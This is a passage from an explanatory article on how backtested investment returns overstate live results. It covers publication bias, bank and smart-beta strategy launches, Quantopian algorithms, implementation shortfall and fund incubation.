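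Falck and colleagues conclude that the balance of evidence favours overfitting, but their strongest variable, publication year, doesn't settle the matter. Strategies published later may come from more heavily searched data, but they may also have faced faster competitors, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge. Later strategies also spend more of their published life in the weak years after 2004. The measures of complexity and fragility are better evidence of overfitting, but they explain half as much as publication year. Ease of trading is an indirect measure of competition, since it doesn't measure how much money followed each strategy.

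### How much of the original return was luck

Researchers can also estimate overfitting from the original t-statistics. *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2018) used 156 portfolios and estimated that correcting for publication bias lowers the original returns by only 12%. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) reviewed estimates from three research teams and put the correction at 10% to 15%.

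The simplest version of the method applies the earlier shrinkage calculation for the best of many backtests to t-statistics, whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the true values vary across researchers' ideas with a standard deviation of $\sigma_\theta$, then on average a fraction $\sigma_\theta^2/(1+\sigma_\theta^2)$ of a measured t-statistic is real.

The published results can be used to estimate $\sigma_\theta$, the standard deviation of strategies' true t-statistics. Chen and Zimmermann rebuilt 207 published predictors, and 183 had t-statistics above 2. Of those, 121 (66%) were also above 3, compared with about 6% expected for worthless strategies that exceed 2 by luck. A $\sigma_\theta$ of about 3 fits the published distribution, which implies that on average 90% of a measured t-statistic is real and 10% is luck.

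This reassuring figure depends on McLean and Pontiff's long original samples, which averaged 27 years. If developers had chosen the same strategies from five-year backtests, $\sigma_\theta^2$ would be about 1.7 instead of 9, and luck would account for about 38% of the measured return.

The method also assumes that every result with a t-statistic above 2 has the same chance of publication. If researchers try several versions of an idea and publish the strongest, high t-statistics will be too common in the journals, and the model's estimate of the real differences between ideas will include some of that luck. The mined accounting ratios avoid this problem because nobody selected them. About a third have t-statistics above 2 or below -2, compared with 5% for worthless strategies, so real patterns are common in this kind of data. However, the mined ratios don't show how much tuning went into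 the published strategies.

Chen and Zimmermann conclude that luck explains about 12 points of the roughly 50% fall, and that the other 38 points reflect a real decline in expected returns. They don't extend this conclusion to the rest of finance. Predictors of the whole stock market's return have a much worse record than predictors of differences in return between stocks. Of 21 market predictors that had appeared to work in real time, only 10 even had the same sign when other researchers repeated the analysis.

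Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, also defend the published research. They rebuilt 153 factors in 93 countries and report that 82.4% of the US factors that were significant in the original papers still are. An earlier study by Hou, Xue and Zhang had reported 35%. A longer sample and different portfolio construction methods raised the rate to 55.6%, and removing factors that were never significant originally raised it to 61.3%. The rest came from testing alpha (the return left after subtracting what exposure to the market would have earned) instead of the raw return.

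The 82.4% figure is not a test of overfitting, because the data include the original samples. In the years after those samples, average alpha fell 47%, from 0.49% to 0.26% a month, which is similar to the declines in the other studies. The disagreement is mainly about how to interpret the drop.

Jensen and colleagues also tested factors on data from before the original samples, when nobody could have traded on the papers. They measured how strongly a factor's in-sample alpha predicts its alpha in other years. If ordinary luck were the only problem, each extra 1% of in-sample alpha should go with about 0.9% outside the sample. They found 0.57% in the earlier years and 0.26% in the later ones. Competition after publication can explain why the later figure is lower than the earlier one, but not why the earlier one is below 0.9%. Linnainmaa and Roberts, who had also used older data, concluded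 that most return patterns based on accounting data were probably products of data snooping. Chen and Zimmermann reply that older markets were different, so a pattern could be real and still be weaker in them. The older data can't distinguish overfitting from such a change in the market.

Some of these researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. Kelly and Pedersen also work for the investment manager AQR, and Falck and Rej work for Capital Fund Management, another investment manager.

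### What it means to call a finding false

In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (2014), Harvey, Liu and Zhu argue that most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false. They count a factor as false if it fails a stricter test that allows for the number of factors tried. Of 296 significant published factors, between 80 and 158 fail, depending on the test. This definition of "false" explains much of the apparent conflict with an overfitting estimate of 10% to 15%.

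Chen and Zimmermann object that a finding can fail a strict test and still be true. A predictor with a t-statistic of 2.5 falls short of a hurdle of 3, but the chance that its true return is zero depends on how common real predictors are. They simulated Harvey and colleagues' own statistical model and found that only 8.8% of the predictors with a t-statistic above 1.96 had a true return of zero. Among those with a t-statistic between 1.96 and 3, 81% were real.

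*Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* reaches a similar result in a single line. By Bayes' rule, the share of false findings among those with a t-statistic above 2 in either direction is

$$P(\text{false} \mid |t|>2) = \frac{P(|t|>2 \mid \text{false})\,P(\text{false})}{P(|t|>2)} \le \frac{5\%}{33\%} \approx 15\%.$$

The 33% is the share of the mined accounting ratios that pass, and the inequality holds because P(false) cannot exceed 1. A less cautious estimate of P(false) lowers the bound to 9%. The mined ratios provide the outside evidence that, according to López de Prado and Fabozzi's proof, published results alone cannot. The argument assumes that researchers find significant results at least as often as a computer that tries ratios blindly. This is reasonable for predictors built from accounting data, but harder to defend for a search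 through something like ticker letters.

Harvey and colleagues therefore ask which findings have strong enough evidence, while their critics estimate how many are real. An investor also needs to know how large the return is. A predictor whose true return is a tenth of the published figure still counts as a true finding, so returns can fall sharply even if few findings are false.

### Why these are not trading records

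In all of these studies, researchers calculate the returns of rebuilt portfolios from databases, usually before costs, rather than measuring what investors earned. They generally assume that an investor could have sold short every stock the strategy required. The rebuilt portfolios also do not always reproduce the original results. Twelve of McLean and Pontiff's 97 predictors had t-statistics below 1.5 even in the original sample period, partly because some of the original data were no longer available.

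Most of the portfolios also give every stock the same weight, so tiny companies affect returns far more than they could in a large fund. According to Hou, Xue and Zhang, the smallest companies make up 60.7% of American stocks but only 3.2% of the market's value. When Chen and Zimmermann weighted stocks by company size instead, the original returns fell by about 35%, before any loss from overfitting or competition. Trading costs reduce returns further. *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* cites work by Chen and Velikov, who found that published strategies have not been profitable in recent years after accounting for the gap between buying and selling prices.

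## Investment products before and after launch

Banks and fund companies use backtests to sell many strategies. Each product has a launch date, so researchers can compare its simulated performance before launch with its live performance afterward. The sponsor supplies both records. Researchers can make a similar comparison for academic strategies before and after publication, but they have to rebuild those portfolios themselves.

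According to Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016), a bank typically can't change a strategy's rules after launch, so the backtest and the live record usually follow the same rules. But the live record is often that of an index with no money invested in it, so the live results below involve real money only where stated.

Overfitting is one possible reason for a fall in performance after launch. Another is launch timing, where sponsors release a product when its type of strategy has just done well and is easy to sell. Comparing the product with similar ones can help distinguish the two. An overfitted product should beat similar products in its backtest and then stop beating them after launch. With launch timing, the whole group does well before the launch and worse afterwards.

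### Bank strategies

Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) compared the backtested and live performance of 215 strategies from investment banks. These products, which the banks call alternative beta, follow fixed rules for profiting from well-known patterns, such as momentum, in stocks, bonds, currencies and commodities. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. The median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, and the median decline across strategies was 73%. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, reports that only 18 of the 215 did as well live as in the backtest, while 65 had negative live Sharpe ratios.

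Chance could explain most of the 65 negative ratios. If every strategy had a true ratio of 0.31, about a quarter would still be expected to show a negative ratio over 4.6 years, and the actual share was 30%. Chance in the live period is a much less likely explanation for the fall in the median.

As with published strategies, complexity gives some of the best evidence of overfitting. The percentage drop in Sharpe ratio after launch was over 30 points larger for the most complex bank strategies than for the simplest. The strategies meant to profit from cheap stocks also had only a weak and unstable link to the returns of cheap stocks, which suggests that some of them never captured the pattern they were sold on.

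The financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 could have distorted the comparison. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the median fall was still 62% when Suhonen and colleagues compared only the three years before launch with the three years after. This doesn't remove the crisis completely, because the three years before launch still include it for a strategy launched in October 2010, like the one they chose as typical.

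By a rough calculation, overfitting could explain the whole fall in the Sharpe ratio, from 1.20 to 0.31, if each product were the best of about 300 independent versions. Over 10.7 years, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.31, so the fall is 2.9 standard errors. If all 300 versions had a true ratio of 0.31, the best would be expected to beat it by about that much through luck. If the versions had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, a bank would need nearly 30,000 of them for each product. A computer can run that many backtests, but some of the fall probably had other causes, such as changing markets or understated costs.

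Banks also withdraw products, which a sample of surviving strategies leaves out. *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* gives figures from Clear Alpha, the asset manager that Lennkh co-founded. Since 2010, banks had retired 1,677 products, about two in five, and kept 2,434. The Sharpe ratios of the retired strategies had fallen by 90% after launch, compared with 73% for those still live.

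The two-in-five figure includes separate entries for versions of the same strategy in different currencies or with different amounts of borrowing. After Clear Alpha grouped these together, there were about 110 retired strategies and 300 live ones. Weighting the two falls by those numbers gives an average of about 78%, so leaving out the retired strategies probably didn't change the overall result much. The 90% fall is also partly bad luck, since banks are more likely to retire a strategy after a poor run. Lennkh also attributes retirements to tougher guidance on benchmarks in 2013, which made it expensive to maintain an index that had no investors.

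Strategies with weak individual results can still perform well in combination. LeCompte's *Alternative Beta Live* describes a 2019 study in which Suhonen and Lennkh combined 349 bank strategies and found a live Sharpe ratio of 0.88 from 2008 to 2017, before costs. Diversification can explain most of the difference between this ratio and the 0.31 for individual strategies. If the strategies had equal volatility and an average correlation of about 0.12, combining many of them with ratios of 0.31 would give 0.88. The stock strategies on their own had a ratio of only 0.21.

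### A larger sample and a peer benchmark

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, published by Chang Liu in April 2026, covers 1,726 strategies that ten institutions sold to professional investors between 2009 and 2025. To compare strategies with different risks, Liu rescaled each one's return above the risk-free rate to a volatility of 10%:

$$\text{adjusted return} = \text{excess return} \times \frac{10\%}{\text{volatility}}.$$

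An adjusted return of 4% is therefore the same as a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. Among the 1,694 strategies with at least a year of live data, the average adjusted return fell from 4.1% in the year before launch to 1.0% in the year after. Volatility was about as likely to fall as to rise after launch, so the decline came mainly from lower returns.

Liu then tested how well a strategy's backtest predicted its live return. Among strategies of the same type launched in the same year, an extra 10 percentage points of adjusted return in the year before launch predicted only 1.4 extra points in the year after. This is weaker evidence of overfitting than it seems, because one year is a very short record. The shrinkage formula for selected scores gives almost the same ratio for a one-year record without overfitting if true Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.4 across strategies.

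The peer benchmark is meant to separate a strategy's own merit from conditions that helped every strategy of its type. Liu sorted the strategies into seven groups, such as momentum, value and carry (earning the difference between a high-yielding asset and a low-yielding one). Each strategy's daily benchmark is the average return of the others in its group. A momentum strategy that earned 6% while its peers averaged 5% has a relative return of 1%.

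| Measure of live return | Extra live return for 10 extra points before launch |
|---|---|
| Adjusted return | 1.37 points |
| Alpha against a market index | 0.25 points |
| Return relative to peers | 0.34 points |

Liu concludes that a backtest mostly reflects conditions that helped its whole group before launch, and very little skill. The drop from 1.37 to 0.34 supports this less than it seems to. The 1.37 already comes from comparing strategies in the same group and launch year, so much of what they shared had cancelled out before Liu subtracted the peer average. The units also changed, because Liu's formulas rescale returns to 10% volatility in the first row but not in the other two. For strategies with 4% volatility, undoing the rescaling would alone reduce 1.37 to about 0.55. When Liu kept the rescaled returns and added the market index's return to the regression as a control, the slope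 hardly changed.

The peer comparison is more useful for measuring the fall itself. The average return relative to peers dropped by 1.3 percentage points a year, a shortfall that shared market conditions don't explain. This figure is hard to compare directly with the 3.1-point fall in adjusted returns, again because of the units.

### Launches in hot markets

To study launch timing, Liu compared each group's return in the year before a launch with the group's long-run average. In the coldest fifth of launches, where the prior-year return was lowest relative to that average, adjusted returns rose by about 0.8 percentage points after launch. In the two hottest fifths, they fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points. The uncertainty for each fifth is large.

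The regression doesn't support this finding. Liu defines the change as the live return minus the backtested one, so a larger fall is a more negative number. The regression relative to peers has a positive coefficient on hot markets, which would mean smaller falls after hot launches, but Liu describes it as evidence of larger ones. The finding therefore rests on the simple comparison of fifths.

That comparison would probably look similar even if banks chose launch dates at random, because an exceptional year for any group of strategies is usually followed by a more ordinary one. The comparison is a good reason to distrust a recent record set in a hot market, but it doesn't show that banks wait for hot markets before launching.

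Liu also compared each launch month with 999 random draws from the months of the preceding three years. On average, a strategy's recent performance was slightly worse at launch than in those other months. Liu concludes that banks did not launch each strategy at its own peak, but could still have timed launches to peaks in the whole group. The result also means that returns were high throughout the three years before launch, without a spike at the end. They then dropped from about 5% a year in the last six months of the backtest to about 0.5% in the first six months live. Overfitting would produce a long stretch of good returns that ends at launch, because a developer chooses the rules for their fit to the whole backtest.

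Liu found no sign that strategies' performance fell further when many similar ones launched in the same year, which is some evidence against crowding. But Liu had no data on the amount of money invested, and the number of launches is a poor stand-in for it.

Liu suggests discounting a backtested return by 5 percentage points for every standard deviation by which the group's recent return exceeds its average. In Liu's example, a currency strategy with a 12% backtested return after a hot year has an expected live return of about −6%. This penalty is too large for the evidence behind it. If conditions at launch are roughly normally distributed, the hottest and coldest fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart on average, so a gap of around 5 points between them implies a penalty of less than 2 points per standard deviation.

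Another test shows the limits of screening products by their backtests. Liu trained a statistical model on the earlier launches to predict which later ones would fail. Among strategies designed mainly to earn returns, the model ranked a strategy with a severe fall above one without a severe fall 81% of the time. This is partly automatic, because a strategy with a high backtest has more room to fall. The model ranked a strategy that lost money above one that didn't only 48% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

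Liu works for Resonanz Capital, the asset manager that supplied the data, and states that the firm has no financial interest in the strategies and took no part in the analysis. However, outsiders can't repeat the work without the data. Returns are measured before transaction costs, so investors will have earned less. About two thirds of the strategies launched between 2019 and 2024, and the results may depend heavily on market conditions in those years.

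The data also leave out strategies that the banks considered but never launched. Including those rejected for weak backtests would probably make the measured fall smaller, because luck had inflated their backtests less, although Liu argues that the omission makes the measured fall a lower bound. The more serious problem is that nobody can count the trials behind each product without the rejected strategies.

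### Index funds with tuned rules

Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) are funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Most follow an index. An ordinary index weights companies by market value, while a "smart beta" index uses other rules, for example to favour cheap or stable companies. Huang, Song and Xiang (2024), in *The Smart Beta Mirage*, collected the index records behind 238 American smart beta ETFs listed between 2000 and 2018. Over an average of 13 years before the ETFs were listed, the indexes had an alpha of 2.77% a year relative to the stock market. Over an average of 6 years afterwards, their alpha was −0.44%. The ETFs themselves, which invested real money, had an alpha of −0.87% after fees.

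In one case, a large index provider released a value index in 1997 that went years without beating the market. In December 2014, the provider released an "enhanced" version with an excellent backtest. An ETF based on the new version soon followed, but the enhanced index then trailed the market.

Huang and colleagues tested launch timing more directly than Liu could. They compared each index with the oldest one on the same theme, so a good period for all value or all momentum strategies would largely cancel out. The newer indexes beat the oldest by an average of 2.74% a year in backtests but trailed it by 0.93% after listing. The indexes' alpha was also lower in the final year before listing, at 1.21%, than over the full backtest. Listing funds after a strong year would have produced the opposite pattern.

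The measured fall in alpha depends on the periods compared. Between the year before listing and the year after, alpha fell by 0.52 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A likely reason is that some indexes were already running before their ETF was listed, so part of their pre-listing record was live and could no longer be tuned. The gap between an index's release and the ETF's listing averaged three years, although the median was only five months.

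The best evidence for overfitting comes from differences in how much freedom the designers had. The table gives the average alpha per year.

| Type of index | Before listing | After listing | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund company had more control over the design | 3.64% | −0.62% | −4.26 |
| Fund company had less control | 1.51% | −0.18% | −1.69 |
| Combines several factors | 4.11% | −0.79% | −4.91 |
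| Value or growth only | 1.16% | −0.60% | −1.76 |
| Used by one ETF | 3.04% | −0.46% | −3.50 |
| Shared by several ETFs | 0.48% | −0.30% | −0.79 |

The groups differ greatly in their backtests but hardly at all after listing, so extra freedom improved only the simulated record. Huang and colleagues judged control partly by whether the index carried the fund company's name or appeared within six months of the listing. This measure is crude, but the other comparisons support the same conclusion.

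Money flowing into the ETFs is a less likely cause, because the performance of smaller funds' indexes fell further than that of larger funds' indexes. This evidence is only moderately strong, since Huang and colleagues measured size after listing, and a fund that does badly tends to stay small. They also restricted the comparison to years after the relevant academic papers were published and still found a fall of about 3 points, so publication can't explain much of the decline.

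Fund companies have good reason to want an impressive backtest. A one-standard-deviation increase in backtested alpha was associated with 6 percentage points more new money per month during an ETF's first year, when the median fund was growing by 11% a month. Huang and colleagues allow that designers may sincerely believe in their backtests, but the pressure to choose the best-looking version is the same whether or not they do.

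### Funds launched after a boom

Launch timing is much easier to see in ETFs that invest in one industry or a popular theme, such as cannabis or working from home. *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space* (Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,007 American stock ETFs, of which 499 were specialised in this way. In their first five years, the specialised funds lost about 6% a year, or about 30% in total, after adjusting for the market and three other common factors. Broad-market funds, which included smart beta funds, had losses too small to distinguish from zero. Both results are based on live returns after fees.

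Specialised funds charge only about 0.15 percentage points a year more. The size of their losses depends on the adjustment for risk, and a model that also accounts for companies' profits and investment reduces the estimated loss to about 4% a year. The losses were no longer statistically significant after the first five years.

Ben-David and colleagues attribute the losses to the price of the stocks at launch. New specialised funds held stocks that had recently risen a lot and received favourable press coverage, which became less favourable soon after launch. A fund company can launch an ETF in as little as 75 days, while a theme is still popular but often too late for investors to profit from it. Such losses can occur even if nobody has searched through thousands of backtests.

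The paths of the underlying indexes help to separate the two causes. Smart beta indexes rose relative to their risk before launch and were roughly flat afterwards, as one would expect if the backtested gains came from luck. Industry and theme indexes also rose before launch but then lost those gains, so an investor who discounted their pre-launch returns towards zero would still have been too optimistic.

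### US rules on advertising backtests

The US Securities and Exchange Commission amended its marketing rule for investment advisers in December 2020. The rule treats backtests as hypothetical performance, along with projections and the results of model portfolios. Advisers may use such figures in advertisements, but they need policies designed to ensure that the figures are relevant to the intended audience's finances and goals. They must also explain the assumptions and risks. The rule sets no standard discount for overfitting and does not specifically require advisers to report the number of trials.

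The SEC (2023) brought its first case under the amended rule against Titan, a company that offered investment strategies through a mobile app. Titan had advertised "annualized" results as high as 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy by assuming that its first three weeks would repeat for a whole year. With compounding, a three-week gain of about 21% produces that figure. This was a projection from a very short record rather than a backtest, but the rule covers both. Titan settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid an $850,000 penalty and $192,454 in repaid gains and interest. The case also covered other failings, including misleading statements about who held clients' cryptocurrency.

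Later cases concerned showing hypothetical performance to the general public. In September 2023, nine advisers agreed to pay a combined $850,000 for doing so on their websites without the required policies, according to PLANADVISER's *SEC Makes 2nd Marketing Rule Charges Against 9 Investment Advisories*. Global Relay's *SEC charges five investment advisers in Marketing Rule enforcement sweep* reports a further $200,000 from five more firms for the same kind of violation.

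## Paper trading compared with real-money trading

A good record in a paper account shows that a strategy's rules worked on prices the developer had never seen. But the orders were only simulated, so it takes real orders to test whether a trader could buy and sell at those prices.

### 888 algorithms on new data

Quantopian ran a website where anyone could write and backtest a trading algorithm. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), Wiecki, Campbell and two colleagues, who all worked for Quantopian, studied 888 of these algorithms, each with at least six months of data from after its development. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later Sharpe ratio (a correlation below 0.16). The later trades were also simulated, so the study measured how well backtests predicted later performance but not the effects of executing real trades.

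The backtests covered 2010 to 2015 and the later period ran from June 2015 to February 2016, according to LeCompte, in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*. Eight months is a short record, and it limits how much any score could explain. Suppose that nobody had overfitted anything and that the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier illustration of shrinkage. With five years of backtest and two thirds of a year of later data, the backtest ratio would explain

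$$R^2 = \frac{0.3^4}{\left(0.3^2 + \tfrac{1}{5}\right)\left(0.3^2 + \tfrac{1}{2/3}\right)} \approx 1.8\%$$

of the later variation. That is about what Wiecki and colleagues found, so the weak correlation can't establish overfitting by itself.

The number of backtests gives better evidence. Users ran their tests on Quantopian's platform, so Wiecki and colleagues could count them, which outsiders can almost never do. The more backtests a user had run, the further the later Sharpe ratio fell below the backtested one. If extra testing had mainly improved the algorithms, both ratios would have risen together. The count leaves out anything users tried elsewhere, and people who test a lot may also favour more fragile strategies, but the relation is what the theory of selection predicts.

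The winner of Quantopian's first trading contest described an extreme case in a forum discussion of the paper by Wiecki and colleagues. To get a good backtest, this user had searched the web for lists of stocks that had done well in the backtest years, then tuned one setting to reduce the largest loss. The algorithm did very well in the contest's one month of new data and then traded $100,000 of Quantopian's real money. The account later fell below $90,000 as the market declined. Picking stocks with hindsight introduces look-ahead bias, which the month of new data did not reveal.

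### Predicting which algorithms will last

Wiecki and colleagues also trained machine-learning models to predict the later Sharpe ratio from many features of a backtest. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It explained 17% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios among algorithms it had not been trained on. The useful features included volatility, the largest fall from a peak, how often extreme returns occurred and whether the algorithm hedged its positions. The most predictive feature was the Sharpe ratio over the last year of the backtest, according to a passage reprinted in Quantpedia's *Quantopian’s Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms*.

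The 17% looks too high for a forecast of lasting quality. Under the assumptions above, the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios would explain only about 6% of the variation over eight months, and luck would account for the rest. To explain 17%, the true ratios would need a standard deviation of about 0.55. In that case, honest backtests should have explained about 10%, and the actual backtests' performance would look much worse.

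A more likely explanation is that the model partly learned what suited those months. The researchers held back some algorithms to test the model, but most of the algorithms shared the same later period. American stocks fell over that period, which would have rewarded hedging whether or not hedged algorithms were better in general. The fall would also explain the negative correlation LeCompte reports between annual returns in the two periods, since algorithms that simply owned stocks would have gained before 2015 and lost afterwards. Wiecki and colleagues give the same warning about their model. A portfolio chosen with the model had a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 on the later data, which is about one standard error above zero for an eight-month record.

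Guecioueur (2023) studied investors who built machine-learning strategies on a trading platform and found that some benefited substantially. The investors' out-of-sample Sharpe ratios varied widely, even among those who used the same data.

Quantopian planned to find good algorithms among its users' work and trade them for investors. It ran a fund with outside money, but returned that money in 2020 after disappointing results and closed the platform later that year. Unlike the study's results, the fund's results came from real-money trading, but its failure can't be attributed to one cause. Overfitted algorithms, trading costs and a bad few years for the fund's kinds of strategy would each have produced the same outcome.

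### The implementation shortfall

Measuring execution requires comparing a real portfolio with a simulated one based on the same decisions. Leinweber (2002), in *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management*, calls the simulated version a paper portfolio. It holds every position the investor decided on, bought at the midpoint of the bid and ask prices quoted when the decision was made. It incurs no commissions or taxes, and its orders never move the market. Jack Treynor proposed in 1981 to measure trading costs as the difference between the two portfolios, and Perold (1988), in *The Implementation Shortfall*, gave that difference its name.

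In a hypothetical example, an investor decides to buy 1,000 shares when the midpoint is $50.00, and the stock later closes at $51.00. The paper portfolio makes $1,000. In the real market, the midpoint has risen to $50.10 by the time the order arrives. The investor pays another $0.05 a share because sellers ask more than the midpoint, and the order pushes the average price up by a further $0.10. The investor buys 800 shares at an average of $50.25, then gives up on the other 200 because the price has risen too far.

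| Cause | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 800 × $0.10 | $80 |
| Spread | 800 × $0.05 | $40 |
| Market impact | 800 × $0.10 | $80 |
| Commission | 800 × $0.01 | $8 |
| Missed trades | 200 × $1.00 | $200 |
| Implementation shortfall | | $408 |

The real profit is $592, so the investor loses about two fifths of the paper profit. In general, for a purchase,

$$\text{shortfall} = Q_{\text{bought}}\,(P_{\text{paid}} - P_{\text{decision}}) + Q_{\text{missed}}\,(P_{\text{end}} - P_{\text{decision}}) + \text{fees}.$$

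Nearly half the shortfall in the example comes from shares the investor never bought, which a broker's statement would not show. If the stock had fallen to $49.00 instead, missing those 200 shares would have saved $200. But a strategy that predicts prices well will tend to miss its best trades, because the price moves away before the order fills. A limit order, which buys only at a stated price or lower, tends to fill on bad trades, because it fills most easily when the price is falling through the limit. Software that assumes a fill whenever the market touches the limit will therefore record too many good purchases.

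A simulation can include the quoted spread and a realistic delay. Market impact is much harder to simulate because it depends on what the price would have done without the order, which nobody can observe. The displayed price is a poor guide for large orders. Leinweber gives the example of an investor who wants to trade two million shares of a stock whose one-cent spread applies to only 200 shares.

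### Value Line on paper and in practice

The best-known example of the shortfall involves Value Line, which publishes weekly rankings of about 1,700 American stocks. Leinweber reports that from 1979 to 1991, a paper portfolio following its recommendations returned 26.2% a year, while Value Line's actual fund returned 16.1%. Over 12 years, those rates would turn $10,000 into about $163,000 and $60,000, respectively.

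Leinweber attributes the gap to the cost of implementation. The fund made the trades the newsletter recommended, but waited briefly after publication so that it didn't buy ahead of subscribers. That delay probably cost it a lot, since subscribers would have been buying the same stocks as soon as they read the list. The paper portfolio's returns were calculated as if it could buy before they did.

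Trading costs may not explain all of the ten points. Management fees and cash holdings also lower a fund's return, and its managers may depart from the recommendations. The Value Line Fund's managers did so in later years. *Winning Stock Picker's Losing Fund*, a newspaper report, describes a new manager who was restructuring the fund to follow the rankings "in a much more stringent fashion." The fund's long real-money record was also less impressive than the paper record suggested. CBS News reports that over the 15 years to June 1999, the fund returned 17.14% a year and an S&P 500 index fund returned 19.06%.

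### High and low estimates of trading costs

Most researchers have to estimate trading costs from public prices, and many of their estimates were high enough to eliminate the profits of well-known strategies. *Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz, 2012) reviews this work. Lesmond, Schill and Zhou (2003) found that trading costs cancelled the profits from momentum. Korajczyk and Sadka (2004) estimated that momentum funds that only buy stocks would stop being profitable when they reached a size between $2 billion and $5 billion.

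Frazzini and colleagues used one large investment manager's internal trading records, which were more informative than public prices. They covered $721 billion of trades in 19 developed markets from 1998 to 2011. For each order, the records included the intended trade price from the manager's model, the price when trading began and the prices actually paid, so the researchers could measure most of the shortfall directly.

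The average shortfall was 0.13% of the amount traded. Market impact, which in these figures includes the spread and commissions, accounted for 0.12 percentage points of that, and price moves between the decision and the start of trading made up the rest. The hypothetical purchase above cost about four times as much per dollar bought, even excluding the missed shares. When Frazzini and colleagues weighted trades by their value, the average rose to 0.20%, because the largest trades were the most expensive.

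They concluded that actual costs were less than a tenth of earlier estimates. A portfolio that replaces all its stocks every month sells and buys its full value 12 times a year, so a cost of 0.13% per trade takes 3.1% a year and a cost of 1.3% takes 31%. For a portfolio that replaces all its stocks once a year, the figures are 0.26% and 2.6%.

Patient trading explains much of the gap. The manager's software split orders into small pieces of random size and mostly waited for other traders to accept its price. Earlier studies estimated costs for the average trader, including those in a hurry, and for academic portfolios that were not designed to reduce trading costs. Frazzini and colleagues calculated that a momentum strategy in American stocks could reach $52 billion before trading costs eliminated its profit, while a short-term reversal strategy, which buys last month's losers, could reach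 only $9 billion.

These capacity figures are less certain than the average cost estimates. Large companies accounted for 97% of the money traded, and the average order was only 1.2% of a stock's daily volume. A $50 billion fund would probably have to trade much larger amounts, so its estimated costs come from a model fitted mostly to smaller orders. The manager might also have avoided stocks that are expensive to trade, which would make the measured costs lower than what others would pay. Frazzini and colleagues checked for this by looking only at the first trades after clients added money to portfolios that had to follow a benchmark, where the manager had no choice of stocks, and found the same costs.

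The researchers also have a commercial interest. Frazzini and Israel worked for the investment manager AQR, and Moskowitz consulted for it. *Trading Costs* (Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz, 2018), the later version of the study, extended the records to $1.7 trillion of trades and again found costs about a tenth of earlier estimates. Swedroe, in *Trading Cost Truths*, identifies AQR as the source of that version's trading data. According to Institutional Investor's *AQR Investor Worries Over Trading Costs May Be Overblown*, the study's cost model accurately predicted the costs of two large index funds run by other companies. This is useful outside evidence, although index funds trade less urgently than many strategies do.

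Other researchers compare a factor's return on paper with what investors could earn from it, which captures more than the cost of each trade. Patton and Weller (2018) estimate the cost of following a factor as the gap between its reward on paper and the reward mutual funds received for the same exposure, before fees. *Tradable Risk Factors for Institutional and Retail Investors* estimates a gap of 2% to 4% a year between several standard factors and versions that investors could hold. A gap that large is consistent with the AQR records, because a fund can trade cheaply and still earn much less than a paper strategy if its rules forbid short selling or if it skips trades to save on costs.

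Low costs also don't guarantee a profit. Chen and Velikov's *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* examined 204 published strategies and, using only the years after 2005, estimated the average strategy's expected return at 0.04% a month after the spread. This estimate leaves out market impact and the fees for borrowing stocks to sell short, which average 0.10% to 0.20% a month. Most of these strategies had already lost much of their return before costs, so even a small cost could remove the rest.

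### Trial runs chosen after the fact

Trading with real money avoids the problem of simulated prices, but it doesn't prevent selection bias. In a practice called incubation, fund companies sometimes start several small funds privately and later open some of them to the public. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in incubation outperformed other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk, but that this advantage disappeared once they opened to the public.

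Very little selection can produce a lead of that size. Suppose two funds are run without skill, their risk-adjusted returns have a volatility of 10% a year, and the company waits two years before opening the better one. Each fund's average return then has a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year. The better of two independent draws lies on average 0.56 standard errors above the mean, so the chosen fund would show an advantage of about 4 points a year.

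*Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, from the Darden School of Business, gives an example from Evans's research. A firm incubated about a dozen funds, and one of them returned 30%. After heavy publicity, investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, but its performance as a public fund was mediocre.

Selection may not be the only cause of the reversal. Some companies subsidise their private funds and stop when the funds go on sale, according to *Star Creation*. New money can also make a fund too large for the trades that worked when it was small. *Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans, 2009) found that companies were more likely to open funds with high total returns, while risk-adjusted returns did not affect the decision. If so, companies weren't directly choosing funds on the measure that later fell, which makes it more plausible that subsidies and size contributed.

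Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, confirmed an average advantage of up to 3.41% a year during incubation, but found that companies also released many funds that had underperformed. These tended to be in categories that attract a lot of investors' money. Companies therefore don't always select funds for the luckiest record, but the average incubation record is still misleading.

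Paper accounts cost almost nothing, so the best can be picked from a much larger pool. One Quantopian user suggested ignoring backtests and choosing algorithms on six months of new data alone, then warned that with more than 60,000 users some good results would be luck. The earlier formula for the best of many trials gives an expected Sharpe ratio of about 3.9 over eight months for the best of 888 independent algorithms with no edge. That record would be out-of-sample for the person who wrote the algorithm, but not for a company that used the record to choose which algorithm to fund.

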